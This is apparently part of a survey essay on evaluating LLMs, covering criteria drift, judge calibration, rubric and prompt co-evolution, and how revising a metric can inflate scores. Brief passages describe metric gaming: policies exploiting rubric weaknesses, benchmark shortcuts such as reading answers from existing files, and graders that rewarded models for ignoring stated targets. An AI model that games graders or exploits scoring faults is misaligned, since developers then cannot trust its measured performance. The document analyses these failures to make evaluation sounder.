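When people change their criteria after reading outputs, they may have learned something about the task or only about those outputs. In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) examined this with five dietitians, five maths teachers and ten people who had used a dietitian's or tutor's services. Each participant read a prompt and listed what a good answer should contain, then read three models' answers and revised or extended the list. Five language models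 did the same.

Some of the later criteria corrected real faults. After an answer recommended the paleo diet and carb cycling for weight loss, a dietitian added a rule that excluded both. Another dietitian wanted answers to call a cereal's sugar content "high" rather than "likely high" once it passed a set level. Before they saw the outputs, the dietitians had written no criteria about how easy an answer was to understand. Afterwards they wrote 4.2 on average, presumably because it is hard to anticipate how text will be confusing before reading it.

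Other criteria described features the answers already had. One answer began by stating whether a food was a good choice, and a dietitian then required answers to say this "right away". Participants who saw bulleted lists began to ask for them. The experts', lay users' and models' criteria became more alike, perhaps because everyone had read the same three answers.

The models relied most heavily on the outputs. After reading a solution to an equation, one model added a criterion requiring the response to identify multiplying both sides by 4 as the next step. Such a criterion can't reveal an error in the solution it came from, and a correct solution that used another method would fail it. Unlike the people, the models did not add criteria for things the answers had left out or got wrong.

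Szymanski and colleagues ask how much of this is criteria drift and how much resembles overfitting in machine learning, where a model fits its training data too closely. Their experiment can't distinguish the two because nobody applied the new criteria to fresh answers. A team could test this by writing criteria after reading one batch of outputs, then checking whether they still separate good from bad in a second batch that an expert has graded independently.

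They advise experts to write criteria before seeing any outputs, and then return to look for errors and omissions. Some EvalGen participants wanted to read examples first, which seems to conflict with this advice, but a team can do both if it keeps the first list. The extraction team would write down what "well known" means, read 20 outputs, and record each change to the definition with the output that led to it. A later reader can then see whether the team added a rule because of a fault or because it had got used to the model's usual output.

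*EvalAssist* (Ashktorab, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) gives a clearer example of criteria that fit particular examples too closely. The researchers asked 15 practitioners at IBM to write criteria for an LLM judge and refine them until they were satisfied. When the judge scored each output separately, the most common change was to make a criterion more specific. One participant's criterion for a good summary required details of a dress worn by Vivien Leigh, including its price and the date, so it would work only for one article about an auction. The researchers recommend showing people varied examples while they write criteria, which would expose this problem.

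Some participants also expected the judge to agree with them and changed their own verdicts when it didn't, often because its explanation convinced them. One decided that the judge had been more accurate. The judge may well have been right, but these changes raise its agreement with the human grades without making it any better. A team that wants to measure its judge should record the human grades before anyone sees the judge's verdicts.

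### Calibrating a judge

Judge calibration means changing an LLM judge so that its verdicts agree better with human grades. In effect, it uses the same loop that revises a prompt after a failed check, but the prompt is the judge's own and each disagreement with a human grade counts as a failure.

Exact agreement with human grades is a poor target when one verdict is much more common than the other. If 90 of 100 outputs are good, a judge that accepts everything agrees with the human grades 90% of the time but catches none of the bad ones, so its coverage and alignment are both 0.

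Wahi also spent six rounds calibrating a judge that rated code from 1 to 5, using 54 directories. The table shows how often the judge's score exactly matched the reference score and how far apart the two were on average.

| Round | Change to the judge | Exact matches | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original rubric | 46.3% | 0.67 |
| 2 | Stricter definitions of the scores | 44.4% | 0.69 |
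| 3 | Score limits for a type of memory leak in back-end code | 46.3% | 0.69 |
| 4 | Instructions to verify step by step | 44.4% | 0.65 |
| 5 | Score limits for a similar leak in user interfaces | 42.6% | 0.72 |
| 6 | Reasons before the score | 51.9% | 0.57 |

Four rounds of rewriting the rubric did not improve exact agreement. In the sixth round, Wahi kept the rubric's wording and changed only the output order, so that the judge wrote its reasons before its score. A language model bases each word on the words before it, so the reasons can influence the score only if they come first.

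Wahi concludes that a judge can ignore a rubric but not a fixed output order. That explanation is sensible, but the evidence is thin. The percentages correspond to 23 matches out of 54 in round 5 and 28 in round 6. Even if the new order corrected five directories and spoiled none, five changes would all go the same way by chance one time in 16, and each round was run only once. Round 5 is the right comparison for the effect of the order because it used the same rubric. Over the whole campaign, the judge gained only three matches, from 25 to 28.

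Another weakness is that most of the reference scores came from a model, whose scores were within 0.3 of the human engineers' scores on average. If the scores are whole numbers and each error is one point, about 30% of the model's scores would be wrong. A judge that agreed perfectly with the engineers would then match only about 70% of the model's scores, and would look worse than a judge that made the same mistakes as the model.

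The judge reached 80% exact agreement on the 15 directories used for tuning, but the same prompt reached 51.9% on all 54. Wahi attributes the difference to overfitting, which is likely, since a rule about one type of leak helps only with code that has that leak. But human scores existed for only 15 directories, apparently the same ones, so the judge may have done worse elsewhere partly because the other labels were less accurate. To separate these causes, Wahi would have needed human-scored directories that were not used for tuning.

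### Judges tuned on more labels

Microsoft AI (2026) used many more human labels for an LLM judge that helps select training text from web pages. In a passage quoted in the GEPA project's *Showcase*, Microsoft AI explains that GEPA optimized the judge's prompt using about 2,000 human labels, and Qwen3-30B then used that prompt to score the quality of each candidate document. About 233 billion tokens (words or parts of words) remained after this filtering and some further rules.

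With that many labels, a team can measure agreement much more precisely. An agreement rate of 80% has a standard error of about 10 points on 15 cases and just over one point on 1,000, so Microsoft AI could have set aside half of its labels for testing and still had plenty for tuning. The quoted passage doesn't give the agreement before or after optimization, so we know that a large developer trusted the method but not how well it worked. The judge's errors also matter more here than in a prompt loop, because if it scores a useful kind of page too low, the model is trained on fewer such pages.

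Success stories in the *Showcase* suggest that rewriting a judge's prompt can achieve more than it did for Wahi. At the bank Nubank, GEPA raised the accuracy of judges on two customer-support evaluations from 77.8% to 82.0% and from 68.9% to 88.9%. The optimizer received the human graders' written reasons as well as their verdicts. That may explain part of the difference from Wahi's result, since a reason can show how to change a rubric. Nubank's judges may also have started from weaker prompts.

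Nubank also compared verdicts from GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 Mini using Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Kappa rose from 0 to 0.745, which makes it safer to replace the larger model with the cheaper one. But two related models can agree on the same mistakes, so their agreement can't replace agreement with people.

Dropbox tuned a judge that rates how relevant search results are. With the open model gpt-oss-120b, a measure of squared error fell by 45%, from 8.83 to 4.86. With the much smaller gemma-3-12b, it fell from 46.88 to 17.26, while the share of replies in a broken format fell from 40% to under 3%. Some of the smaller model's improvement may therefore have come from replies the software could now read rather than from better judgement. Dropbox reports that adapting the judge to a new model now takes one or two days instead of one or two weeks, which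 makes it more practical to recalibrate whenever the model changes.

Ellis and colleagues tuned a judge of errors in transcripts of doctors' conversations with patients, using a metric that weighted the judge's mistakes by how serious they were. The tuned judge reached 90% accuracy and a kappa of 0.816. Unequal weights make sense there because missing a dangerous error in a transcript is much worse than flagging a harmless one. EvalGen's alignment score doesn't account for that difference, since it gives coverage and false failures equal weight. One of the nine practitioners had asked for something similar, a separate limit on false failures for each criterion, because some requirements "must absolutely pass" and others can occasionally fail.

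## Systems that revise prompts and evaluators in turn

Nubank and Dropbox tuned their judges in a separate step, against existing grades. In co-evolution, the loop that revises the prompt also tunes the judge. Only a few systems do this with two prompts. It is more common to train a model's weights together with the rubrics used to grade it.

### SceneGen's two revisions

*ELMES+* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for testing how well language models teach. The tests cover 330 scenarios (11 subjects, three age bands and ten kinds of task). A good rubric for explaining a poem to a nine-year-old is useless for planning a physics lesson, so a component called SceneGen writes and revises the rubrics.

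It starts from four qualities, which the researchers drew from at least 70 interviews with education experts: teaching method (weight 0.4), personalisation (0.3), creativity (0.2) and values (0.1). For each scenario, a model turns these into specific metrics, each with a description and examples of good and bad answers. One round goes like this:

1. A model follows a generation prompt to write test questions and answers.
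2. A judge scores each answer from 1 to 5 on every metric and gives its reasons.
3. A model reads the lowest-scoring items and rewrites the generation prompt to prevent the faults that recur.
4. A model looks at the average and spread of each metric's scores, and rewrites the descriptions and examples of metrics that seem too strict, too lenient or unable to tell answers apart. The names and weights stay the same.

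Liu and colleagues added safeguards to SceneGen against mistaking a changed standard for better data. SceneGen freezes some items from the first round as an anchor set, rescores them under later metrics, and warns if their average score shifts too far. It also stores the generation prompt and metrics with the highest weighted average, and reverts to them when a later version fails to beat that average. The loop stops early once the gains become small.

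### Why the rollback rule fails

Liu and colleagues keep each criterion's name and weight fixed so that scores "remain comparable across iterations", but the judge marks answers against the criterion's description, which can change. If "adapts to the pupil's level" becomes "identifies the pupil's misconception and corrects it", the same answer can get a different mark under the same criterion name.

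Suppose the current answers average 4.6 under lenient metrics. SceneGen tightens the metrics, and the same answers would now average 3.8. The revised generation prompt produces better answers, which average 4.2 under the stricter metrics. Since 4.2 is below 4.6, SceneGen discards both the better prompt and the better metrics. When it loosens a metric instead, it can keep a worse prompt because the easier standard raises the score. Comparing averages this way therefore tends to keep corrections that loosen the metrics and undo those that tighten them.

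The published pseudocode makes this worse because, after a rollback, the next revision starts from the restored metrics but uses the scores from the rejected ones. If the rejected metrics were strict and gave low scores, the revising model may treat those scores as a sign that the restored metrics are too strict and loosen them further.

The anchor set could have prevented the mistake in the example. If the anchor average also falls by 0.8 when the metrics change, the stricter standard is probably enough to explain the lower score. But SceneGen only issues a warning, and the rollback rule doesn't take it into account. The check also compares each round only with the one before, so several small shifts can add up without triggering a warning.

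A rollback rule can work if the system rescores the best version's saved items under the new metrics before comparing prompts. Rescoring makes the choice between prompts fair, but it doesn't show whether the new metrics are better than the old ones. Showing that would require human grades for the anchor items, which SceneGen doesn't have.

The generation prompt produces both the questions and the answers, so it can also raise the average by producing easy questions. This may have happened, since the strongest models scored close together on the generated tests, and Liu and colleagues suspect a ceiling on the tests' difficulty.

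The generated rubrics separated GPT-5 from the weaker Qwen-2.5-72B, with the largest gaps in creativity and values. The human grades come from four other scenarios, which experts wrote by hand. Eleven experts graded four models' answers without knowing which model wrote each one. InnoSpark, a model specialised for education, averaged 3.98, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro at 3.92, DeepSeek-R1 at 3.53 and GPT-4o at 3.41.

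Liu and colleagues' results for guided tutoring don't support their conclusion that LLM judges rank models much as people do. The human experts gave Gemini 3.94 and placed it second, while the LLM judges Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 gave it about 1.6 and placed it last. Gemini had misread the problem, but the experts still gave it credit for its teaching. The study also doesn't compare SceneGen's revised rubrics with its first drafts, so it can't show whether the revisions helped.

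### DUET and the few systems like it

*DUET* comes closest to the cycle that Shankar and colleagues proposed in 2024. Its solver edits spreadsheets, serves customers or answers financial questions, and its grader inspects the work with tools and returns a score and a critique. Both started with empty prompts in most of the experiments. An update agent revises the grader's prompt in odd-numbered rounds and the solver's in even-numbered rounds, and the limit on the number of edits shrinks over time.

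The update agent has no reference answers, so it has to examine the finished files and the record of the run to find the grader's mistakes. It can also search the web for good practice. After each round, DUET tests both prompts on labelled validation cases and keeps track of the best solver prompt and the best grader prompt separately. A version that ran for a fixed number of rounds without this selection did about as well.

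The table shows test results in percent, averaged over three runs with Claude Opus 4.8. The benchmarks' own evaluators scored the solver, so DUET's grader could not inflate the solver's scores. Grader agreement is how often the grader preferred whichever of two outputs had the better benchmark score, with half credit for ties.

| | Finance questions | Customer service | Office work (GDPval) | Spreadsheets |
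|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solver, empty or minimal prompt | 92.8 | 80.3 | 47.6 | 72.6 |
| GEPA with the initial grader | 94.4 | 83.3 | 50.7 | 82.8 |
| GEPA with the benchmark's evaluator | 95.9 | 82.0 | 50.7 | 83.0 |
| DUET, revising both prompts | 96.5 | 89.4 | 52.2 | 84.7 |
| DUET, revising only the solver, with the benchmark's evaluator | 96.0 | 86.1 | 54.9 | 84.7 |
| Grader agreement before | 67.9 | 88.7 | 68.4 | 71.9 |
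| Grader agreement after | 75.0 | 89.3 | 78.5 | 72.8 |

DUET beat GEPA on all four benchmarks, but the fifth row suggests that much of its lead came from its way of revising the solver. With a fixed evaluator, that method did about as well as full co-evolution. (That evaluator had reference answers, of course, which a team starting a new task may lack.)

Further tests on the finance questions show that the two improvements are only loosely connected. Revising the grader while the solver stayed fixed raised grader agreement only to 68.8%, so the grader did seem to benefit from changes in the solver. It is less clear that the solver benefits from a better grader. DUET normally returns to tasks whose scores have recently changed most. When it took the tasks in a fixed order instead, grader agreement ended at 62.7%, below where it started, yet the solver still improved a great deal, reaching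 95.9%.

DUET alternates updates between its two prompts, which is meant to show which revision caused a change in score. This did better than revising both prompts every round. But a task may not come up again for several rounds, and by then both prompts may have changed, so the cause of a change in its score may still be unclear. This problem does less harm in DUET than in SceneGen because DUET uses labelled cases to make its final choice.

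Melcer and colleagues had also revised two prompts together, an idea they credit to a 2024 method by Do and colleagues. Their version uses the correct answers only to improve a critic's prompt, then uses the critic's verdicts to improve the solver's prompt. This arrangement produced the false rule about never answering "unknown". Overall, it brought no reliable gain over showing the optimizer the correct answers directly. On the truth-telling puzzles, a critic that scored answers from 0 to 100 did significantly worse when each new prompt automatically replaced the old one.

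Other systems sound similar but revise only the evaluator. *Bi-Level Prompt Optimization for Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) optimizes one prompt for describing an advertising image and another for grading it, and both prompts are part of the judge.

### Training a model and its rubrics together

In a related group of systems, reinforcement learning changes the weights of the model that answers questions, called the policy, and of a model that writes the rubrics. *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) explains why a fixed rubric becomes less useful during such training. Let αᵢ be the probability that the policy gives answer i, and Eᵢ the evaluator's score for it. The expected score is Σ αᵢEᵢ, so moving a small probability ε from answer j to answer i changes it by

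ε (Eᵢ − Eⱼ)

Once every answer meets every criterion, all the scores are the same and can't guide training any further. The rubric writer therefore earns a reward for criteria that separate the current answers. But a rubric that scores the worst answers highest separates them just as well as one that scores the best answers highest, so training also needs another way to establish which answers are better.

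Li, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *EVOLM*, use time for this. One model, Qwen3-8B, writes both answers and rubrics, and training switches between the two jobs every 50 steps. A small judge, which never changes, applies each rubric to a current answer and to one from 20 to 100 steps earlier. The rubric's reward is

0.7 × (score of the later answer − score of the earlier one) + 0.3 × (1 if the format is valid, otherwise 0)

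This method needs no labels, but it depends on the policy improving. If the policy starts to exploit a weakness in the rubrics, its later answers will exploit it more than its earlier ones, and the reward will favour rubrics that score the exploit highly, even if the judge is frozen.

EvoLM averaged 69.3% over 12 outside benchmarks, many of them with checkable answers. The average was 68.3% when the rubric writer was trained first and then frozen, and 66.7% with rubrics from GPT-4.1. The one-point lead over the frozen version comes entirely from coding and open-ended chat. It is also small compared with the effect of other choices. For example, replacing the 1.7B judge with a 4B one lowered the average by 2.8 points.

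For pairs of health answers, EvoLM's rubrics also agreed with expert-written rubrics about which answer was better 58.4% of the time, compared with 52.5% for GPT-4.1's rubrics. Guessing would give about 50%.

After training, the rubrics more often contained the expected answer. For a problem about the largest rectangle with a perimeter of 48, one rubric gave 80% of the weight to whether the area was 144, which even a small judge can check. But if the rubric contains a wrong answer, the judge will penalise correct ones, and the policy may well make the same mistake because the same model wrote the rubric.

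*EvoRubrics* (Ding, Huang and colleagues, 2026) relies on existing rubrics for medical questions. Its rubric writer gets equal rewards for producing rubrics that separate the answers, cover varied criteria, resemble the existing rubric, and help the policy revise its answers to score higher on the existing rubric. The policy and the rubric writer both change at every training step. The table gives results for Qwen3-4B. MT-Bench scores are out of 10 and the others are percentages.

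| | HealthBench Hard | RaR-Medicine | MT-Bench, first turn | FollowBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 22.5 | 56.0 | 7.82 | 47.8 |
| Training with the existing rubrics only | 27.8 | 42.2 | 6.04 | 32.5 |
| EvoRubrics | 36.6 | 60.5 | 7.74 | 53.9 |
| EvoRubrics without existing rubrics | 34.0 | 41.7 | 6.55 | 34.5 |

Without the existing rubrics (last row), the model still improved on HealthBench, the source of its training questions, but its other three scores fell well below the original model's. Some of that loss came from an earlier round of training on sample answers, which had already lowered those scores. In this version, a rubric also earns a reward when revised answers score higher under that same rubric, which favours criteria that are easy to satisfy on request. Ding and colleagues ran each experiment once, and the same model judged the training and test answers, so the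 size of the gains is uncertain.

DynamicRubric uses ranked answers instead. Its rubric writer is given the policy's current answers and writes yes/no criteria with weights from 1 to 5. A frozen model then checks the answers against these criteria. If a share v of the answers meets a criterion, it adds v(1 − v) to the reward. This amount is highest when half the answers pass, and it would stay the same if every yes and no were swapped.

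To correct the direction, the frozen model also applies the criteria to seven answers with a known ranking, which the rubric writer hasn't seen. The rubric writer receives a higher reward when the scores follow that ranking. These answers are an anchor set that influences training, whereas SceneGen's anchor set can only trigger a warning.

With both rewards, the rubrics picked the better answer 58.1% of the time on average over six benchmarks. Accuracy was 56.9% without the ranked answers and 52.7% without the reward for separation. The ranked answers added only 1.2 points, though they might matter more in a longer run, where errors in direction can build up.

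The trained policy's win rate on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2 rose from 38.5% to 67.1%, compared with 58.5% under fixed rubrics from a much larger model. In a second round of training, an updated rubric writer improved the policy more than the previous one did on all four writing and chat benchmarks. This second comparison is more direct evidence for co-evolution because the two versions started from the same policy.

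WeChat now uses a model trained this way to answer searches. In a test on live traffic, it increased the number of searches, the time people spent and their positive reactions, but the size of the gains is confidential. The comparison was with the previous production model, so it doesn't show how much the changing rubrics contributed.

### Forge: new training cases, same metric

A system can also use failures to change the training cases while the metric stays fixed. *Failure-Guided Co-Evolution of Prompts and Training Data* (Yuan and Qian, 2026) describes Forge, which revises prompts much as GEPA does but also sorts failures by their underlying cause. In one run, an agent followed only five of six matching artists on Spotify. Later it accepted only two of ten payment requests. Forge recorded the same cause for both failures because the agent had read only the first page of results each time.

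When the best validation score stops rising, a model writes new cases that target these causes. Another model checks that each case is correct and that it tests the intended weakness. Accepted cases join the training set. The validation cases and scoring stay fixed, so Forge can compare prompts from different rounds directly.

Forge writes four kinds of case. In one example, the program had answered "Michael J. Fox" where the benchmark expected "Michael Andrew Fox":

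- **Positive:** the same requirement in a new setting, here the full name of another actor.
- **Negative:** a question where the correction would be wrong because it asks for a professional name.
- **Boundary:** the original question with one change, so that "Michael J. Fox" becomes correct.
- **Stress:** another full-name question, with misleading information about people who have similar names.

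The example also shows a risk of keeping the metric fixed. The program had found the right person, and many human graders would have accepted its answer. Forge treated a failure caused by an overly strict metric as a fault in the prompt, and wrote more training cases to enforce that metric.

Across eight benchmarks, Forge raised the average score from 55.7% to 72.2%, while GEPA reached 65.3%. Forge's prompt search alone reached 64.2%. Adding cases based on randomly chosen examples lowered this to 62.4%, so extra data alone didn't explain the gain.

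Yuan and Qian then gave Forge's cases to other methods, including ACE, which builds up a structured collection of advice. They kept each method's budget the same. Each entry shows the test score in percent without and with the new cases.

| Task | MIPROv2 | ACE | GEPA | GRPO (changes weights) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 68 → 73 | 70 → 73 | 66 → 75 | 57 → 65 |
| Financial labels | 67 → 70 | 69 → 71 | 68 → 74 | 69 → 73 |
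| Legal judgment | 38 → 47 | 54 → 57 | 50 → 55 | 43 → 51 |

A single gain of two or three points could easily be luck, but all 12 scores rose, including those of methods that had no part in creating the cases.

### Fixing the requirements first

Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution without an Oracle*, also keep the evaluator's criteria fixed, but improve individual outputs instead of a prompt. Their system, MADE, has a model break a request into requirements that a judge can answer yes or no. For a chart, these might include whether it is a scatter plot and whether it has a title. MADE then generates four solutions, and the judge marks each requirement and explains the faults. MADE keeps the best solutions, and a model revises them using the judge's comments. After three rounds, MADE returns the solution that meets the most requirements. Since the requirements never change, a higher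 score can't come from an easier standard, although the judge can still be wrong.

On DevAI, a benchmark of software projects, MADE met 61.9% of the requirements, compared with 39.9% for the best competing system. Its first set of solutions had already reached 48.5%, so the later rounds added about 13 points. On a set of difficult instructions, the share of outputs that met every constraint rose from 72% to 95%. On a chart-drawing benchmark, the result fell from 59.9 to 54.3 out of 100 when the judge returned scores without comments.

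MADE met more requirements without completing more projects. The share of DevAI projects it completed fell from 3.6% to 1.8% over the rounds, while the best rival completed 5.5%. These percentages match two, one and three projects out of 55, so the differences could be due to chance. But MADE's selection rule counts every requirement equally, so a solution that meets nine of ten can be kept round after round even if the software can't work without the tenth.

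A fixed list also doesn't allow for criteria drift. If the model omits a requirement at the start, the judge can't add it later, even when the solutions make the omission obvious.

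## When the metric is changed to fit the prompt

Unlike MADE, most teams revise their metric as they go. They usually do this while looking at the current prompt's failures, when it can be hard to tell whether a change corrects the metric or only makes it easier for that prompt to score well.

### How a metric bends

Nobody has to cheat. The extraction team could make each of these changes in good faith:

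- The judge rejects a second-division football club because a stranger wouldn't recognise the name. Someone points out that any football fan would, so the team changes the criterion to "someone who follows the subject would recognise the name".
- Three posts mix two languages, and the prompt fails all of them. The team decides that such posts are rare and drops them. The score was 14 out of 20, or 70%, and is now 14 out of 17, or 82%.
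- The judge scores outputs from 0 to 1, and the pass mark is 0.8. Several outputs at 0.75 look fine, so the team lowers the pass mark to 0.7.
- The team tunes the judge to agree with human grades, but every graded output came from the current prompt. The judge may then treat that prompt's layout as a sign of quality and mark down equally good answers from another prompt.

Two participants in the EvalGen study loosened their "proper nouns" rule, much as the team loosens its definition of "well known".

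Any of these changes may be justified. The bias comes from which outputs the team checks. Suppose 70 of 100 outputs are good, and the metric fails ten good ones and passes ten bad ones. The score is 70%, which is correct. The team then reads only the failures and corrects the metric's ten mistakes among them. Every correction is sound, yet the score rises to 80% with no change in the outputs, because the ten bad ones still pass.

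The best-documented cases come from benchmarks, whose maintainers publish their corrections. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) describe a set of 24 tasks in which an agent has to reproduce results from scientific papers. They examined the tasks that agents got wrong across 12 runs, found more errors in the tasks, removed five and regraded one. This round covered only wrong answers, whereas an earlier one had also covered correct answers. The five tasks may well have been faulty, but removing them would raise the score of an agent that failed all five and passed 17 of the other 19 from 71% to 89%.

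Checking the successes can have the opposite effect. Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust* describes a comparison by Buleandra, of Anthropic's Applied AI team, in which a newer model seemed to have improved substantially. The transcripts showed that the model habitually limited the number of rows its database queries returned, which happened to avoid a fault in the test program. After Buleandra fixed the fault, much of the improvement disappeared. A team that investigated only disappointing scores would have reported the full improvement as real.

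### Choosing the measure after seeing the results

Statisticians know this problem from ordinary experiments. Suppose a researcher tests a useless treatment and measures five unrelated outcomes, each with a 5% chance of a false positive. The chance that at least one outcome looks significant is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. If the researcher reports only that outcome, readers will think the risk of a false positive was 5%.

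The same thing can happen with two equally good prompts. Suppose the team considers five reasonable revisions of the metric, each of which shifts the new prompt's measured lead by a random amount with a standard deviation of 4 points. If the shifts are independent, the revision most favourable to the new prompt will show a lead of about 4.7 points on average. The team may have had a good argument for that revision, but it probably had good arguments for the other four too.

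The usual remedy is preregistration, in which researchers record their measures and analysis before they see the results, though they can still change the plan. In *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* (2026), the researchers fixed the data, wording and selection criteria before a pilot study, used the pilot to choose the remaining settings, and froze those before seeing any response in the main study. Zhang and Yang made 17 amendments to the plan for their comparison of judge versions, but recorded each one before seeing the results it affected. A prompt team can apply the same idea by settling the metric on one batch of outputs and comparing prompts on another.

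### Four scores instead of two

Suppose the extraction team's old prompt passed 60 of 100 posts. Several rounds later, a new prompt scores 81 under a new metric that uses the looser definition of "well known", and the team reports a gain of 21 points. To find out how much of the gain came from the prompt, the team has to score both prompts under both metrics.

| | Old metric | New metric |
|---|---|---|
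| Old prompt | 60 | 78 |
| New prompt | 62 | 81 |

The new prompt is 2 points better under the old metric and 3 points better under the new one. If S(p, m) is the score of prompt p under metric m, the reported gain splits like this:

S(new, new) − S(old, old) = [S(new, old) − S(old, old)] + [S(new, new) − S(new, old)]

21 = 2 + 19

This calculation changes the prompt first and the metric second. In the other order, the metric accounts for 18 points and the prompt for 3. Either way, nearly all of the gain comes from the metric, and a difference of 2 or 3 points on 100 posts could easily be luck. If the team saved the outputs, it can get the two missing scores by grading them again.

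Opus 4.5's rise from 42% to 95% on CORE-Bench also combined two changes, a new agent program and corrected grading. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, the maintainers' account from December 2025, reports that under the original grading the model scored 42% with their own agent program, CORE-Agent, and 78% with Anthropic's program, Claude Code. The maintainers then checked the Claude Code answers by hand, accepted them on eight tasks with grading errors, and removed a task that depended on a dead web link, which raised the score to 95%. If the program changes first, it accounts for 36 points of the rise and the new grading for 17. The split can't be calculated in the other order because the account doesn't include CORE-Agent's score under the corrected grading.

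The public leaderboard, *CORE-Bench Hard*, has the same gap, because it gives a hand-corrected score only for the top entry. The second-placed agent's 62% still comes from the old grading, which may have rejected some of its correct answers too.

Nadgir and colleagues later revised the benchmark more thoroughly, looking at passes as well as failures. They found 15 tasks with errors and 20 that allowed shortcuts, such as reading the answer from a file that already contained it. On the revised version, they report 82.1% for Opus 4.5 with CORE-Agent and 89.7% with Claude Code, so the gap between the programs was under 8 points instead of 36. The comparison is imperfect because ten of the 39 tasks were new and only the Claude Code run used the model's extended reasoning. But it suggests that the original benchmark may have exaggerated the difference between the two programs.

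### A gain that only the new metric shows

Four scores are not always enough. Suppose they are 60 for the old prompt and 60 for the new one under the old metric, then 60 and 80 under the new metric. If the team changes the prompt first, the prompt adds nothing and the metric adds 20 points. If it changes the metric first, the metric adds nothing and the prompt adds 20. The gain belongs to the combination, which statisticians call an interaction:

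S(new, new) − S(new, old) − S(old, new) + S(old, old) = 80 − 60 − 60 + 60 = 20

In the first example, the interaction was only 1 point.

Two different histories could produce these scores. In one, 20 posts mention a celebrity only by nickname, such as "CR7" for the footballer Cristiano Ronaldo. With the old prompt, the model copies the nickname, and the judge rejects it as obscure. With the new prompt, the model writes the full name, but these outputs still fail because the old metric includes a code check that every name must appear word for word in the post. The team notices the mistake and changes the check to accept full names. The old prompt's score stays the same because its outputs never include the full names. In this case the new prompt is better, and the old metric couldn't detect the improvement.

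In the other history, the 20 posts mention only obscure people. The new prompt lists them anyway and describes each as "widely known". The old judge ignores the description. The team then rewrites the judge's instructions to "take the description into account", and the new judge treats it as true. The old prompt's score again stays the same because its outputs never include that claim, but this time the new prompt's outputs are no better.

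Scoring the saved outputs again can't separate these histories, because both produce the same four numbers. Each metric is also one of the things in dispute, so neither can show that the other is wrong. The team needs evidence that doesn't come from either metric:

1. It collects new posts that nobody has used to revise the prompt or the metric.
2. It runs both prompts on them.
3. People who took no part in the revisions grade the outputs in random order, without seeing which prompt wrote them or how either metric scored them.
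4. The team compares the two prompts' pass rates, then checks which metric agrees better with the grades.

With 100 new posts, the results might look like this:

| | Old metric | New metric | Blind grades if the new prompt resolves nicknames | Blind grades if it only claims fame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old prompt | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| New prompt | 60 | 80 | 80 | 60 |

Real grades would be less tidy, but 100 posts are enough to detect a difference this large. If the graders' verdicts on the two prompts differ for 30 posts, the standard error of a 20-point gain is about 5 points.

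The graders should receive the post and an explanation of what the lists are for, but not the new rubric. If they use it, their grades will mainly show whether people can apply it consistently. Even with blinding, a grader who sees "widely known" in every second output will soon guess that those outputs belong together, and may believe the claim just as the judge did. The team can reduce the second risk by asking graders to look up unfamiliar names.

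### For and against changing the metric

Initial criteria are often wrong, and freezing them preserves the error. The CORE-Bench maintainers ran each paper's code three times and accepted any numerical answer inside a 95% prediction interval calculated from the three results. But when all three runs gave exactly the same number, the interval shrank to that single number, so a tiny rounding difference counted as a wrong answer. The fault was hard to notice when the best agents scored about 20%, because they seldom got far enough to trigger it.

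A faulty metric can penalise a system for following instructions. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had several tasks that told the model to reach a stated score, but the grader required it to exceed that score. According to Anthropic, models that followed the instruction scored lower than models that ignored it. An optimizer using that grader could have raised a prompt's score by adding an instruction to disregard stated targets.

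Wahi describes a similar fault in a check on quotations from contracts. The program compared an agent's quotation with the passage a reviewer had marked, and passed it only if at least half of all the distinct words in the two appeared in both. Agents that quoted the important sentence without the standard preamble often failed, though human readers considered them correct. Keeping that threshold would have rewarded the optimizer for making every quotation longer.

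An evaluator can also become outdated when the system changes. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) argues that teams should revise an evaluator both after errors and whenever they learn that the system it grades is about to change. In its experiments, some judges did not have access to material that the system had to follow. Repairs based on those judges' verdicts left the system worse than before on two of three document collections, and using more capable judges did not make up for the missing material.

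One reason to avoid frequent changes is practical. The CORE-Bench maintainers acknowledge that revising the scoring makes results hard to compare over time. A team that changes its metric every week may see its scores keep rising without knowing whether its outputs are improving.

A revised metric may also be no better than the one it replaces. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) used GEPA to rewrite the prompts of judges meant to detect omissions in clinical notes. The new prompts changed how readily the judges reported a fault but did not make them better at telling incomplete notes from complete ones, so a stricter judge would catch more bad notes but also reject more good ones. *Rubrics as an Attack Surface* (Ding, Pang and colleagues, 2026) found that edits to a rubric can pass benchmark checks and still shift a judge's preferences on other material.

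These objections justify controlling changes to the metric, but not forbidding them. A team that finds its metric rejecting correct answers should repair it, or the optimizer will keep revising the prompt to fit the faulty metric. The team should make the repair between comparisons and score the old prompt again with the repaired metric before claiming any further gain.

### Tests of a legitimate change

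The two examples suggest four tests:

1. **The team can justify the change without mentioning the current prompt.** "Two correct roundings of the same number should both count" is such a reason. "The new prompt keeps failing this check" is not.
2. **The team applies the new metric to all the old outputs, including those that passed.** This reveals a change that mostly makes the standard easier, as in the example where the old prompt rose from 60 to 78.
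3. **Blind graders support the change.** They judge outputs on which the two metrics disagree, since the other outputs can't show which metric is right.
4. **The new metric agrees better with human grades on new cases.** These must be cases that nobody consulted when revising it.

The first test takes the least effort and is the easiest to satisfy after the fact. Almost any concession has a respectable general reason, including the one about football clubs, so it helps to write the reason down before calculating the new score. It also helps to ask what Wahi asks of new prompt instructions, which is whether the rule would still be correct if someone replaced every test case. The rule about rounding would be, but a rule that exempts posts in two languages might not be if many users write such posts.

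CORE-Bench's corrections easily pass the first test. They failed the second in December 2025, because the maintainers had corrected only one agent's score. They also failed the third, because the people who checked the answers knew which agent had written them. The corrections may still be right, but comparing the corrected 95% with the runner-up's uncorrected 62% doesn't measure the gap between the two agents.

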